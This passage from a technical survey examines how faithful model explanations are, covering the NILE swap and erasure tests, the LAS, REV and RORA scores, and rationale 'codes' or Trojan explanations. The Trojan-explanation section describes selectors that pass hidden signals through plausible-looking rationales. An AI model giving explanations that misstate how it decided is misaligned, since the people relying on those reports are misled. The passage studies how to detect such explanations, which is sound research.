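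Kumar and Talukdar support their objection to pipelines by citing the contradictions that Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues found in ExplainThenPredict's explanations. Given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the system explained one hypothesis with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside." The second explanation looks like the output of a generator that had already selected the contradiction label and was filling in a template.

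This evidence is suggestive at best. The 2019 study points out that two inconsistent explanations can both be faithful if the model actually reasoned badly about one of the inputs. The contradictions were also uncommon, as the search found an estimated 443 distinct, realistic cases from 9,824 test pairs.

Writing three explanations makes it harder to predict the label from the templates, because every pair now has all three styles. But another shortcut appears once the processor also receives the premise and hypothesis. In the Independent design, the processor uses the same weights for every explanation, so only the explanation indicates which label is being scored. Its style is enough to do that. If the explanation contains "implies," the processor can use the premise and hypothesis to score whether the pair is an entailment. The score need not depend on whether the explanation is true,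 or even whether it is about the same pair.

Kumar and Talukdar tried to block this shortcut with extra training examples. For a pair labeled entailment, the processor was trained to score the pair's own entailment explanation above entailment explanations drawn at random from other pairs. All of these explanations share the same style, so the processor couldn't use style to tell them apart. Strictly, NILE refers to the models with this extra training, and NILE-NS to the version without it ("NS" refers to the missing negative samples). NILE exists only in the Independent and Aggregate designs. The extra training barely lowered test accuracy, from 90.9–91.1% for NILE-NS to 90.7–90.9% for NILE.

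### The erasure test favors the wrong model

Kumar and Talukdar followed ERASER's idea of keeping or deleting the rationale, but measured accuracy instead of probability. They erased either the premise and hypothesis or the explanations at test time, without retraining. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on SNLI's development set, a held-out portion of the data.

| Model | Design | Explanations only | Pair only | Pair and explanations |
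|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE-NS | Independent | 69.4 | 33.8 | 91.6 |
| NILE-NS | Aggregate | 74.5 | 33.8 | 91.6 |
| NILE-NS | Append | 72.9 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| NILE | Independent | 46.1 | 33.8 | 91.3 |
| NILE | Aggregate | 40.7 | 33.8 | 91.2 |

NILE-NS looks much more faithful than NILE on this evidence. It recovers the label from the explanations alone on 69.4 to 74.5% of pairs, compared with 40.7 to 46.1% for NILE. Comprehensiveness does not distinguish the two models in the designs they share, because accuracy falls to 33.8% in every case without the explanations. The architecture causes this fall, since an Independent processor that receives no explanations gives all three labels the same score and can only guess among them, and the labels are roughly equally common.

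In the swap test, Kumar and Talukdar kept the premise and hypothesis but replaced the explanation with a randomly selected one that had the same label.

| Model | Design | Own explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NILE-NS | Independent | 91.6 | 88.1 |
| NILE-NS | Aggregate | 91.6 | 89.6 |
| NILE-NS | Append | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| NILE | Independent | 91.3 | 35.3 |
| NILE | Aggregate | 91.2 | 31.6 |

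NILE-NS lost between 2.0 and 3.5 points, while NILE dropped to about the level of guessing. If the dog's entailment explanation were replaced with one written for another pair, about children in numbered jerseys, NILE-NS would most likely still answer "entailment" and present the sentence about jerseys as its reason. A processor that uses the explanation only to identify which label it is scoring would be expected to behave this way.

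The NILE-NS Append model is the clearest case. It labels 72.9% of pairs correctly from the explanations alone, so they carry the label and the model can use them when it has nothing else. Yet it scores 91.2% with the explanations removed and 91.7% with everything present, a difference of only half a point. In this design the processor can compute the scores for all three labels from the premise and hypothesis, and it evidently learned to do so. Comprehensiveness catches this model but misses the other two NILE-NS models, which need some explanation to work but are hardly affected by which one they get.

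(Swapped explanations hurt the Append model more than missing ones, at 88.5% against 91.2%, so it doesn't ignore the text altogether.)

Human judges would not have noticed any of this. Five annotators rated the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. On average they accepted 80.4 to 80.8 of the explanations from NILE-NS, 81.4 to 82.4 from NILE, and 81.4 from the comparison model. The comparison model predicts the label from the pair and then attaches the matching explanation, so the explanation can't affect the label.

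### Why the explanation-only score went wrong

On the development set, the NILE-PH processors, which were trained on explanations alone, predict the correct label from explanations alone 84.7 to 88.5% of the time. NILE-NS is correct roughly 70 to 75% of the time, and NILE less than 50%. All these processors read explanations from the same three generators, so the text can't account for the differences in accuracy.

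NILE's poor result probably comes from the same training that made it sensitive to its explanations. It learned to judge whether an explanation fits a premise and hypothesis, which it can't do when they are erased. The erased input is also out-of-distribution for both models, which never trained on explanations alone, whereas a swapped input still contains a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation.

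Some good explanations can't pass an explanation-only test. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person." Given the premise "A woman is in the park," it correctly explains why "A person is in the park" is an entailment and why "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction. An explanation-only classifier couldn't tell the two cases apart, even if the model had used this fact faithfully in both.

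### How far the result goes

Both tests measure accuracy against the correct labels, while faithfulness concerns the model's own predictions. That difference can't overturn either result here. NILE-NS with the Independent design was right on 91.6% of pairs before the swap and 88.1% after it, so it must have given the same correct answer before and after on at least 79.7% of pairs. NILE with the same design must have changed its answer on at least 56.0%. In the erasure test, the NILE-NS models must have reproduced their own full-input label from the explanations alone on at least 61% of pairs, while the NILE models could have done so on at most 55%.

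A more serious problem is that NILE trained on swaps much like those in the test. Its collapse shows that the training worked, but not that NILE reasons from its explanations. It may have learned only to check for shared vocabulary. An explanation about jerseys has few words in common with a pair about a dog, and a processor that rejected it for that reason would also fail the swap test. A harder test would swap in a false explanation about the same objects, such as "A dog is not an animal." Kumar and Talukdar concede that their fix leaves room for other biases, and claim only that the design makes such biases easier to find and correct.

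The two outcomes of a swap test therefore differ in strength. A prediction that survives is good evidence that the content of the explanation was not needed. A prediction that changes shows that something in the explanation mattered, but it could be almost anything. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, make a similar point about classifiers that read a model's internal representation of a rationale, warning that such a classifier may follow swapped text by exploiting templates. In their experiments on computer code, the classifiers followed swaps almost perfectly, while the models wrote fluent explanations of the wrong algorithm. (The training data paired code with mismatched explanations, so the bad explanations are partly a product of the setup.)

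### Swaps in later models

NILE-NS, a small model from 2020, was insensitive to the content of explanations, but not every later model is. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran a test similar to the same-label swap on Llama 3, a general-purpose language model. They gave it a few human labels and explanations for each pair and had it estimate how a crowd of 100 people had labeled the pair. Replacing the human explanations with relevant ones written by a model made little difference. Replacing them with explanations for the same label from unrelated pairs made the estimates clearly worse, so Llama 3 was using more than the label. But Llama 3 was given these explanations as evidence, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's account of its own decision is faithful.

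Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, swapped explanations among the worked examples in a prompt, whether or not the examples had the same label. Averaged over four language models, accuracy on e-SNLI was 5 to 16 points lower than with examples chosen for their faithful explanations. The two sets of examples were also chosen differently, so the swap may not account for the whole loss. On a set of commonsense questions, swapping human explanations changed accuracy by only 0.2 points.

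Swapping explanations during training can produce the indifference that Kumar and Talukdar were trying to remove. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic word problems, each paired with the correct answer but with the worked solution to a different problem. The models still answered 82% of problems in the training range correctly, but never wrote a valid solution. They succeeded mostly on short problems, with near-perfect accuracy up to four operations but only 20% at fifteen, not far above the 15% a model would get by always answering zero. For the short problems, at least, the models must have found the answer without using the solution they wrote.

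## Scores that correct for explanations that give away the answer

The templates in e-SNLI's explanations often give away the label. Researchers have measured how often a classifier recovers the label from explanations alone, and have drawn opposite conclusions from the results. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter language model, to predict the correct label from human explanations alone. It was right for 97.67% of held-out explanations in e-SNLI and 84.84% in CoS-E v1.0. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also used T5-Base on these datasets and reported about 97% and 85%.

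Wiegreffe and colleagues treat high accuracy as a good sign because it means that the rationales indicate the label. On CoS-E 1.0, the same classifier recovered the correct label from 62.00% of a self-rationalizing model's explanations, but from only 53.47% of those produced by the first half of a pipeline. They count this in favor of the self-rationalizing model. They also tested sufficiency by measuring how much accuracy rises when a classifier receives the input as well as the human explanation. The e-SNLI explanations are nearly sufficient, since adding the input raised accuracy by only 1.05 points. The CoS-E explanations are not, since the rise was 5.58 points on version 1.0 and 12.21 on version 1.11.

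Hase and colleagues call the same quantity label leakage. They want to hold it constant before judging an explanation, because an observer who can read the label off the explanation will predict it correctly even if the explanation contains nothing useful about the input.

An explanation can reveal the label with or without giving a reason for it. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man of the cloth putting a black substance on a man's forehead, the hypothesis is "The men are at church," and the label is neutral. The human explanation, "You can not infer they are at church," states the verdict without giving a reason. Another explanation, "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake," does give one. A trained classifier may recover the label from both, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Hase and colleagues accept that a leaking explanation can be a good one, since most human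 explanations leak, so they keep these explanations and analyze them as a separate group.

### How leakage-adjusted simulatability works

A model is simulatable if an observer, called the simulator, can predict its outputs. Hase and colleagues use a second T5-Base model as the simulator and train it to predict the labels that the explained model gave, including the wrong ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead use the correct labels as the target.

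The simulator has to make three predictions for each item: one from the input and explanation together, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone. To get all three from a single simulator, Hase and colleagues use input dropout, which randomly removes either the whole input or the whole explanation from some training examples. Without it, the simulator relied too much on explanations and did worse from the input alone than a model trained only on inputs, which would have made explanations seem more helpful than they were.

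Let x be an input, ŷ the model's label and e its explanation. Let 1[ŷ | x, e] equal 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ from x and e, and 0 if it does not. For item i, the effect of the explanation is

gainᵢ = 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ]

The gain is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. In one CoS-E example, the question is when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom." The human explanation is just "being able to use," which is one of the wrong options. The simulator was right with the question alone but wrong with the explanation added, so the gain is −1.

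The leakage indicator is kᵢ = 1[ŷᵢ | eᵢ], which is 1 if the simulator recovers the label from the explanation alone. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages the gain within each group, then averages the two results:

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ gainᵢ over the n₀ items with kᵢ = 0

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ gainᵢ over the n₁ items with kᵢ = 1

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Take an invented set of 100 items, 80 of them with leaking explanations.

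| Group | Items | Right from input alone | Right with explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 78 | 22.5 |
| Nonleaking | 20 | 12 | 9 | −15 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 87 | 15 |

The raw gain is 15 points, but LAS is (22.5 − 15) / 2 = 3.75. On average, the explanations raised the simulator's accuracy where they gave the label away and lowered it elsewhere. LAS weights the two groups equally, so each nonleaking item counts four times as much as each leaking one. If the explanations misled the simulator on two more nonleaking items, the raw gain would fall only to 13 points, but LAS would fall to −1.25.

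Explanations in the leaking group can still raise LAS by giving away the label. "You can not infer they are at church" got a gain of 1, the highest possible, because the simulator predicted the label correctly only when it had the explanation. The nonleaking group contains every explanation from which the simulator inferred the wrong label, and such an explanation is also likely to mislead the simulator when it has the input. Some of the drop in accuracy in that group therefore comes from how the items were sorted.

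### What LAS found

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four T5-Base models, each either "rationalizing" or "reasoning" and either "multi-task" or "serial". A rationalizing model writes its explanation to fit a given label, while a reasoning model writes it from the input alone. A multi-task model learns labeling and explaining as two tasks, while a serial model gives the explanations to a classifier as part of its input. The serial reasoning model uses Rajani and colleagues' design.

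| Source of explanations | SNLI: simulator accuracy (%) | SNLI: LAS | CoS-E: simulator accuracy (%) | CoS-E: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| Multi-task, reasoning | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |
| Multi-task, rationalizing | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |
| Serial, reasoning | 93.87 | 0.55 | 82.21 | 3.76 |
| Serial, rationalizing | 99.84 | 6.74 | 88.53 | 10.32 |

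The multi-task reasoning model is the clearest example of what the adjustment can reveal. With the model's explanations, the simulator predicted 93.72% of its SNLI labels, but the model's LAS was −15.83 because its nonleaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. This model writes its explanation without being given its own label, so it can predict one label and write an explanation that supports another. The serial reasoning model had almost the same simulator accuracy but a LAS slightly above zero, so accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

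The scores vary with the random seed and the choice of simulator. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other seeds, the score of −15.83 became −5.55 and −4.66. The same human explanations on SNLI scored 4.31 with T5-Base as the simulator and −1.09 with RoBERTa-Large. Heavy leakage also makes the score less certain, because half of it then depends on a few nonleaking items. For example, the serial rationalizing model's score on SNLI was 6.74 ± 4.53 (95% confidence interval).

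Three of the researchers checked the automatic simulator by doing the same task themselves on 600 items. Their judgments of leakage agreed fairly well with the simulator's (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Agreement on the gain for individual items was weaker, at 0.29. Of the 159 explanations that helped the simulator, only 50 helped the human judges. Most of the others made no difference, often because the judges could already predict the label from the input.

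Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation supported the chosen answer. LAS did not correlate well with these ratings. In a regression on the simulator's three predictions, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could recover the label from the explanation alone. The raw difference was small, with average ratings on SNLI of 3.21 for leaking explanations and 3.02 for the rest. Still, it suggests that people find an explanation more convincing when it makes the answer obvious, so human ratings can't serve as a check on leakage.

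### REV: information beyond a restated answer

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) objects that LAS can't recognize an explanation that only restates the question and answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator," a model could write "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." This adds no information, but it helps a simulator predict the label. The paper makes the same objection to RQ, a score by Wiegreffe and colleagues that measures how much accuracy at predicting the correct label improves when the rationale is added to the input. RQ doesn't control for leakage.

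Chen and colleagues call such a sentence a vacuous rationale and use it as a baseline. They train two evaluators, both versions of T5-Large, on correct labels and human rationales. One evaluator, g′, receives only the vacuous rationale b. The other, g, receives b together with the rationale r. For a label y,

REV(x, y, r) = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y)

where g′[b](y) and g[r, b](y) are the probabilities that the evaluators give to y. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, or how much less surprising the label becomes once the evaluator has the rationale. The theory behind it measures "usable information," meaning the information that a particular kind of model can extract.

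Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60 from the vacuous sentence. A rationale explaining that cold slows decay might raise this to 0.90 and so score log(0.90/0.60), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. A rationale that only repeats the vacuous sentence would leave the probability at 0.60 and score zero. A rationale that made another answer seem more likely and lowered the probability to 0.30 would score about −0.69.

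The main experiment used ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions with more careful human explanations than those in CoS-E. Chen and colleagues compared human rationales with rationales from a T5-Large model in three settings.

| Source of rationale | Average REV on ECQA |
|---|---|
| Humans, for the correct answer | 0.794 |
| Model, given the correct answer | 0.781 |
| Model, answering before explaining | 0.584 |
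| Model, explaining before answering | 0.560 |

Crowd workers who rated 230 examples ranked the four sources in the same order as REV did. LAS and RQ reversed the last two, and both gave high scores to vacuous rationales. REV gave vacuous rationales a low score, as its definition requires. The match between REV and human judgment is encouraging, but it is based on the order of only four sources.

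The baseline already contains the answer, so an evaluator that could identify it there would gain nothing from the rationale. This doesn't happen on ECQA, because the evaluator must identify which part of the sentence is the answer, and "mushrooms" and "fresh" are also candidates. REV can average 0.794 only if g′ gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.45 or less (as a geometric mean). A rationale can therefore raise its score by showing which phrase is the answer, without explaining why it is correct.

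Chen and colleagues partly tested whether naming the answer is enough to score well by scoring 250 sentences that contained the answer but had little to do with the question. These averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human rationales for the same questions, so naming the answer is usually not enough. But for a question about where to put a car near your house, the false sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as high as the human rationale, which scored 0.48.

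On e-SNLI, which has only three possible labels, human explanations scored 0.075 and model explanations scored less than 0.01. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to the use of templates in place of reasoning. The vacuous sentence may also be enough to determine the label. For example, "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" almost certainly means entailment, so no rationale can add much information about the label.

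### RORA: removing the words that leak

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) make this objection to REV in general terms in *RORA*, arguing that the score fails if the baseline determines the label. They also found that a rationale that only restated the question got a REV score of 0.436. This is probably because an evaluator with both the question and the vacuous sentence can find the answer by comparing them. They object that LAS fails when every explanation leaks, because n₀ is then zero and LAS₀ is undefined.

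RORA is meant to measure what a rationale adds to the question once the parts that leak the answer are removed. If R is the rationale, R_L its leaking part, X the input and Y the label, the ideal score is the usable information about Y in R without R_L, for an evaluator that already has X. R_L is hard to separate from the rest of R in ordinary text, so RORA approximates the score in three steps.

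Jiang and colleagues first train an explanation-only classifier, a small, simple model that predicts the label from the rationale alone. They choose a weak model because they expect it to learn shortcuts but not reasoning. They then estimate how much each word contributes to the model's predictions across the dataset, and treat words above a threshold as leaks. Wiegreffe and colleagues used an explanation-only classifier to find good rationales, whereas Jiang and colleagues use theirs to find words to ignore.

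Next, a T5-Base model rewrites the leaking words. For each possible label, it fills them in as if that label were the answer, leaving the rest of the rationale and the true label unchanged. For example, the version written for "false" might change "The answer is True" to "The answer is False" even where the true label is "true," so the phrase no longer predicts the label. Blanking out the words works less well because the gap itself can be a clue. In English, a gap before the main verb often means that a negation is missing.

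Finally, they train an evaluator Φ on all the rewritten versions with a method called invariant risk minimization, which minimizes

Σₑ [ Lₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Lₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Lₑ is the prediction error on the version written for label e. The other term is large if scaling the evaluator's output up or down would reduce that error. Keeping this term small for every version pushes the evaluator to rely on features that work equally well in all of them, rather than on the rewritten words, whose usefulness varies between versions. The weight λ sets how strongly the term is penalized.

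A second model, Θ, learns to predict the label from the question alone. The RORA score is the average over the test items, with their original rationales, of

log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)

The main experiment used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. One is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and its human rationale is "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." Jiang and colleagues compared such lists of facts with three alternatives that give away the answer, one of which was the same facts with the answer attached. A good score should be about the same for the facts with and without the answer, and close to zero for the other two alternatives.

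| Score | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Question and answer restated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without leak removal | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA shows the intended pattern. Without leak removal, "The answer is True" scores 0.673, close to the maximum of 0.693 for a yes-or-no question with even odds. REV also gives the bare answer the highest score and gives the genuine facts a negative one. On ECQA, where the answers differ between questions, REV puts the four types in a sensible order, but LAS scores the bare answer highest, at 0.506 compared with 0.365 for the human rationales.

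Jiang and colleagues then had crowd workers rate rationales by four language models for 229 StrategyQA questions. RORA's correlation with the ratings of individual rationales was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement, though it still leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. RORA's results were stable over a fairly wide range of settings, but with λ above 100 the evaluator began to discard useful features too, and scores fell towards zero.

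RORA's central assumption is that anything a weak model can exploit is a leak. This is reasonable for testing whether a rationale gives the reader new information, but less so for testing how a model reached its label, because the model may itself have used something simple.

### Usefulness or faithfulness

All three scores depend only on inputs, labels and the text of the rationales. Computing them doesn't require changing the explained model's input or looking inside the model. Two models that give the same labels and rationales therefore get the same scores, even if one compares the premise with the hypothesis and the other reacts only to "sleeping."

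The scores may even be higher for an unfaithful explanation than for a faithful one. The faithful rationale for the "sleeping" shortcut just points to that word. This repeats part of the input, so it would probably add little under REV. If the model often gave this rationale, RORA's weak classifier would learn that "sleeping" goes with contradiction and mark the word as a leak. The sentence about the man being awake contains something new and would probably score higher on both, although it misdescribes how this model reached its answer.

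The experiments behind REV and RORA weren't designed to test faithfulness either. In RORA's comparison of language models, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.283, but Jiang and colleagues had given the models the correct answers and asked for rationales, so GPT-4 had made no decision for its rationales to describe. Jiang and colleagues present RORA only as a measure of how informative a rationale is.

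In a similar case, Chen and colleagues added random noise to a model's internal representation of a question about doing housework all day. Without noise, the model answered "get tired" and its rationale had a REV score of 1.36. With heavy noise, it answered "backache," and its rationale, which defined backache as an inability to move in a straight line, scored 1.33. The score barely changed, even though the noise had changed the answer and the rationale had nothing to do with the noise. A faithfulness test should credit accurate explanations of wrong answers, so a high score here isn't wrong in principle, but REV cannot check whether the explanation is accurate.

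LAS has a better claim to measuring faithfulness, since its simulator learns from the explained model's own labels and Hase and colleagues proposed it as an improvement on measures of plausibility. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) identifies two strong assumptions in this use of simulators. The first is that agreement between a rationale and a label is enough evidence of the model's reasoning, and the second is that the simulator reasons much as the explained model does. Using the explained model as its own simulator would not help, because it would already predict its own label perfectly from the input, so adding the rationale could not improve the prediction.

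Chan and colleagues also disagree with REV and RORA about what the best possible rationale is. They want a score to measure how well a rationale agrees with the model's label, so they think the label itself should score highest, whereas RORA is meant to give a bare label a score near zero. The dispute over explanation-only accuracy therefore also arises over how to judge these scores.

A model can also have a high LAS without needing its explanations. The serial rationalizing model, which had the highest LAS on SNLI, writes an explanation for every possible answer and scores each one together with the input, much as NILE does. Kumar and Talukdar's swap test found that models built this way can keep nearly all their accuracy when given explanations from other pairs. Nobody ran that test on Hase and colleagues' model, so it may depend more on its explanations, but its LAS can't show whether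 it does. Hase and colleagues also trained some models to write explanations that raise the simulator's accuracy while leaking less. That training rewarded changes in the text but didn't require the text to describe how the model chose its label.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) separates usefulness from faithfulness more directly, and with larger models. GPT-5-mini predicted how a model would answer a second question about a passage, with and without seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning on the first question. Reasoning written by Llama-3-8B improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's answers. At most about 5.8 points reflect something particular to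 Llama, and even those could come from its answering habits, such as how readily it says that a passage contains no answer.

A simulator may also make little use of the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested language models of up to 15 billion parameters as simulators of text classifiers. On several datasets, a simulator that received only the task description and the class names predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs, even though half of those outputs were mistakes. Explanations added little. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1," simulators had to rely on the explanations. But an "explanation" that only named the hidden class beat every real concept-based method. They recommend including such a leaking baseline in every simulatability test, and they treat simulatability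 as a measure of usefulness, separate from faithfulness.

Low scores are more informative about faithfulness than high ones, at least for LAS. If explanations repeatedly make a competent simulator worse at predicting a model's labels, many of them probably support labels the model did not choose, and an explanation that supports "neutral" poorly explains why a model answered "contradiction." The multi-task reasoning model's negative score on SNLI is evidence of this kind. A low score on a single explanation is weaker evidence, since the simulator may have misinterpreted it. A low REV or RORA score may mean only that the rationale was short, obvious or already contained in the question.

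## What can be proved about sufficiency and the decision process

Let f be the model under study, e(x) its rationale for input x, and g an explanation-only classifier. If g has high accuracy when scored against f's own labels, then g(e(x)) = f(x) for most inputs. Many researchers infer from this that the content of e(x) caused f to output its label.

A classifier can predict the label from a rationale even when f's decision didn't depend on what the rationale claims. The classifier may infer the label from the rationale's style, or from which words the selector picked, without using the claim. Even if it does use the claim, f may never have represented that claim, or may have represented it without the label depending on it.

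### The model assumption

Inferring a model's decision process from sufficiency usually relies on an assumption that few papers state. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many of the evaluations they surveyed rely on it, and they named it the model assumption. It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They present it as a working definition in the literature and leave open whether it is valid.

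If two deterministic models reason in the same way, they will make the same predictions. The converse is false, because two programs can agree on every input and still work differently. For example, one program can decide whether a whole number is even by dividing it by two, and another by looking up its last digit in a list.

The explanation-only test infers a shared decision process from matching outputs, which is not a valid inference. The comparison is also indirect, because the model f receives the input x while the classifier g receives only the rationale e(x). High accuracy therefore means that f agrees with the whole process of writing the rationale and then reading it. If the rationale's writer already had f's label, f is itself part of that process, and high accuracy shows only that g can recover the label from the rationale.

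Disagreement is better evidence than agreement. As a corollary of the assumption, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from those of the model it interprets. This requires only the safe half of the assumption, that models which reason the same way make the same predictions. In an explanation-only test, though, g can predict wrongly even when the rationale is faithful, because a faithful rationale such as "A woman is a person" can fit more than one label.

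Under a further corollary, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Suppose one model compares the premise with the hypothesis and another reacts to the word "sleeping." They might give identical labels on a test set in which nobody in a premise is asleep. Faithful rationales for the two would have to differ, so a method that explained both correctly would be unfaithful under the corollary. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a similar experiment, in which researchers trained models to copy another model's predictions while producing different explanations. Whether that discredits the explanations depends on whether the copies also reasoned differently.

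### A perfect score from "the" and a comma

An explanation-only classifier can be accurate even when the rationales consist of tokens that appear in every input. Suppose that half of a set of film reviews are positive and that every review contains both the word "the" and a comma. A classifier f reads the whole review and labels it. A selector then returns "the" if f's label is positive and a comma if it is negative. An explanation-only classifier trained on these rationales only has to map "the" to positive and the comma to negative. It recovers f's label every time, including when f is wrong, so its accuracy against the correct labels equals f's.

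The rationales explain nothing, since all positive reviews get the same one, whatever the reviewer liked. The meaning of the two symbols is also irrelevant, because the selector could swap them and a retrained classifier would again score 100%. Every review contains "the", so finding it in a review leaves the probability that the review is positive at 0.5. The probability rises to 1 (if f is always right) only when we learn that the selector returned "the", so all the information comes from the selector's choice.

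DeYoung and colleagues' scores would usually expose this code, because they are computed from f's own predictions. If f gives the full review a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives "the" 0.50, the sufficiency score is a poor 0.45. Deleting one "the" would barely change the prediction, so the comprehensiveness score would also be poor, close to zero. But if f predicts positive by default for nearly empty texts, "the" would get a good sufficiency score on positive reviews.

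Researchers have known about such codes since at least 2019. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls them degeneration and gives the example of a selector that returns the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. These rationales are short and sufficient, so to rule them out the paper also requires the remaining text to be much less informative about the label than the rationale is. A one-word code fails this condition because the rest of the text still reveals the label. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) discusses a version that uses a comma for one label and a period for the other.

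Trained systems can end up doing something similar. In one beer review shown in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), the selector picked only a period, and the predictor correctly labeled the beer's appearance as positive. The paper calls this example cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

### Codes that look like reasons

A comma offered as a reason would make any reader suspicious, but *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how a code can escape notice. In the basic version of the code, a black-box classifier labels the full text, a selector passes on the first word for "positive" or the first two for "negative," and another classifier decodes the label from that selection. The selector can then add a comprehensive rationale beside the cue. This gets around the condition on the leftover text, and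 the last classifier can still use only the cue.

In a more deceptive version, the selector returns the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the label already chosen, so the result looks like a sensible rationale. A single network could learn to imitate both the black box and the selector, and the system would then look like an ordinary pipeline.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call these Trojan explanations, meaning that the rationale carries information in a way its reader would not expect. They tested whether existing pipelines allowed this by training a new classifier on the mask alone, which is the pattern of selected and unselected positions without any words. On IMDB film reviews, it predicted one pipeline's decisions 69.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For FRESH, a pipeline that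 trains its selector and predictor separately, the figure was 54.2%.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used the pattern. A mask is also as long as its text, so the length of the review may account for some of the accuracy. A companion experiment with a better baseline predicted the decisions from the selected text's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, then from the same features of the full text. The selected text gave better predictions in every comparison, by 0.8 to 6.6 points. The signal is real but weak, and a predictor that relied on it alone would do badly.

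The other example is more troubling because it contains no strange symbols. An invented review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran," then passes "disappointed" to the predictor. Since it passes that word only after classifying the review as negative, the word predicts the label as well as "Iran" does. The word "disappointed" fits a negative label, so nobody could guess from the rationale that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision.

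In both kinds of case, a pipeline that supposedly selects and then predicts makes a hidden prediction first. Kumar and Talukdar made much the same objection to pipelines that write free-text explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the order explicit. The model first labels the full text, the selector then looks for words that support that label, and a final step checks that the same model gives those words alone the same label. This builds the original-model sufficiency test into the system. It guarantees that the words can support the label. They can't have caused it, since the selector chose them afterwards, and the design doesn't guarantee that they include all the evidence the model used.

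### Why joint training favors codes

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that a common way of training selectors rewards encoding. The selector and predictor train together to maximize

E[log q(y | selected features) − λR(s)]

where q is the predictor's probability for the correct label y, s is the selection, R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of features selected, and λ is its weight. A feature may be a word or a pixel. Suppose that the input fully determines the label and that there are at least as many features as labels. The best solution then selects at most one feature per input.

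The proof constructs the code by assigning each label its own position. The selector classifies the input and selects the feature at the position for that label. The predictor only has to look up which position is visible, so a larger selection adds to the penalty without improving the prediction. With two labels, returning one word for one label and nothing for the other would incur a lower penalty than returning "the" for one and a comma for the other.

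A theorem about the best solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it, but L2X came close. L2X trains its selector and predictor jointly, and it classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly from a single selected pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image.

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to detect this. It trains a separate evaluator on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is random, the pattern of gaps carries no information about the label, and the evaluator can learn only from the visible values. At its optimum, it gives the true probability of the label given those values. When EVAL-X was given the single pixels that L2X selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. REAL-X, their own method, also trains its predictor on randomly hidden features, and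 its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X.

The evaluator would do no better than chance on "the" and a comma, because both are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Hooker and colleagues' retraining would not detect the code, because the retrained model can learn to decode the selections.

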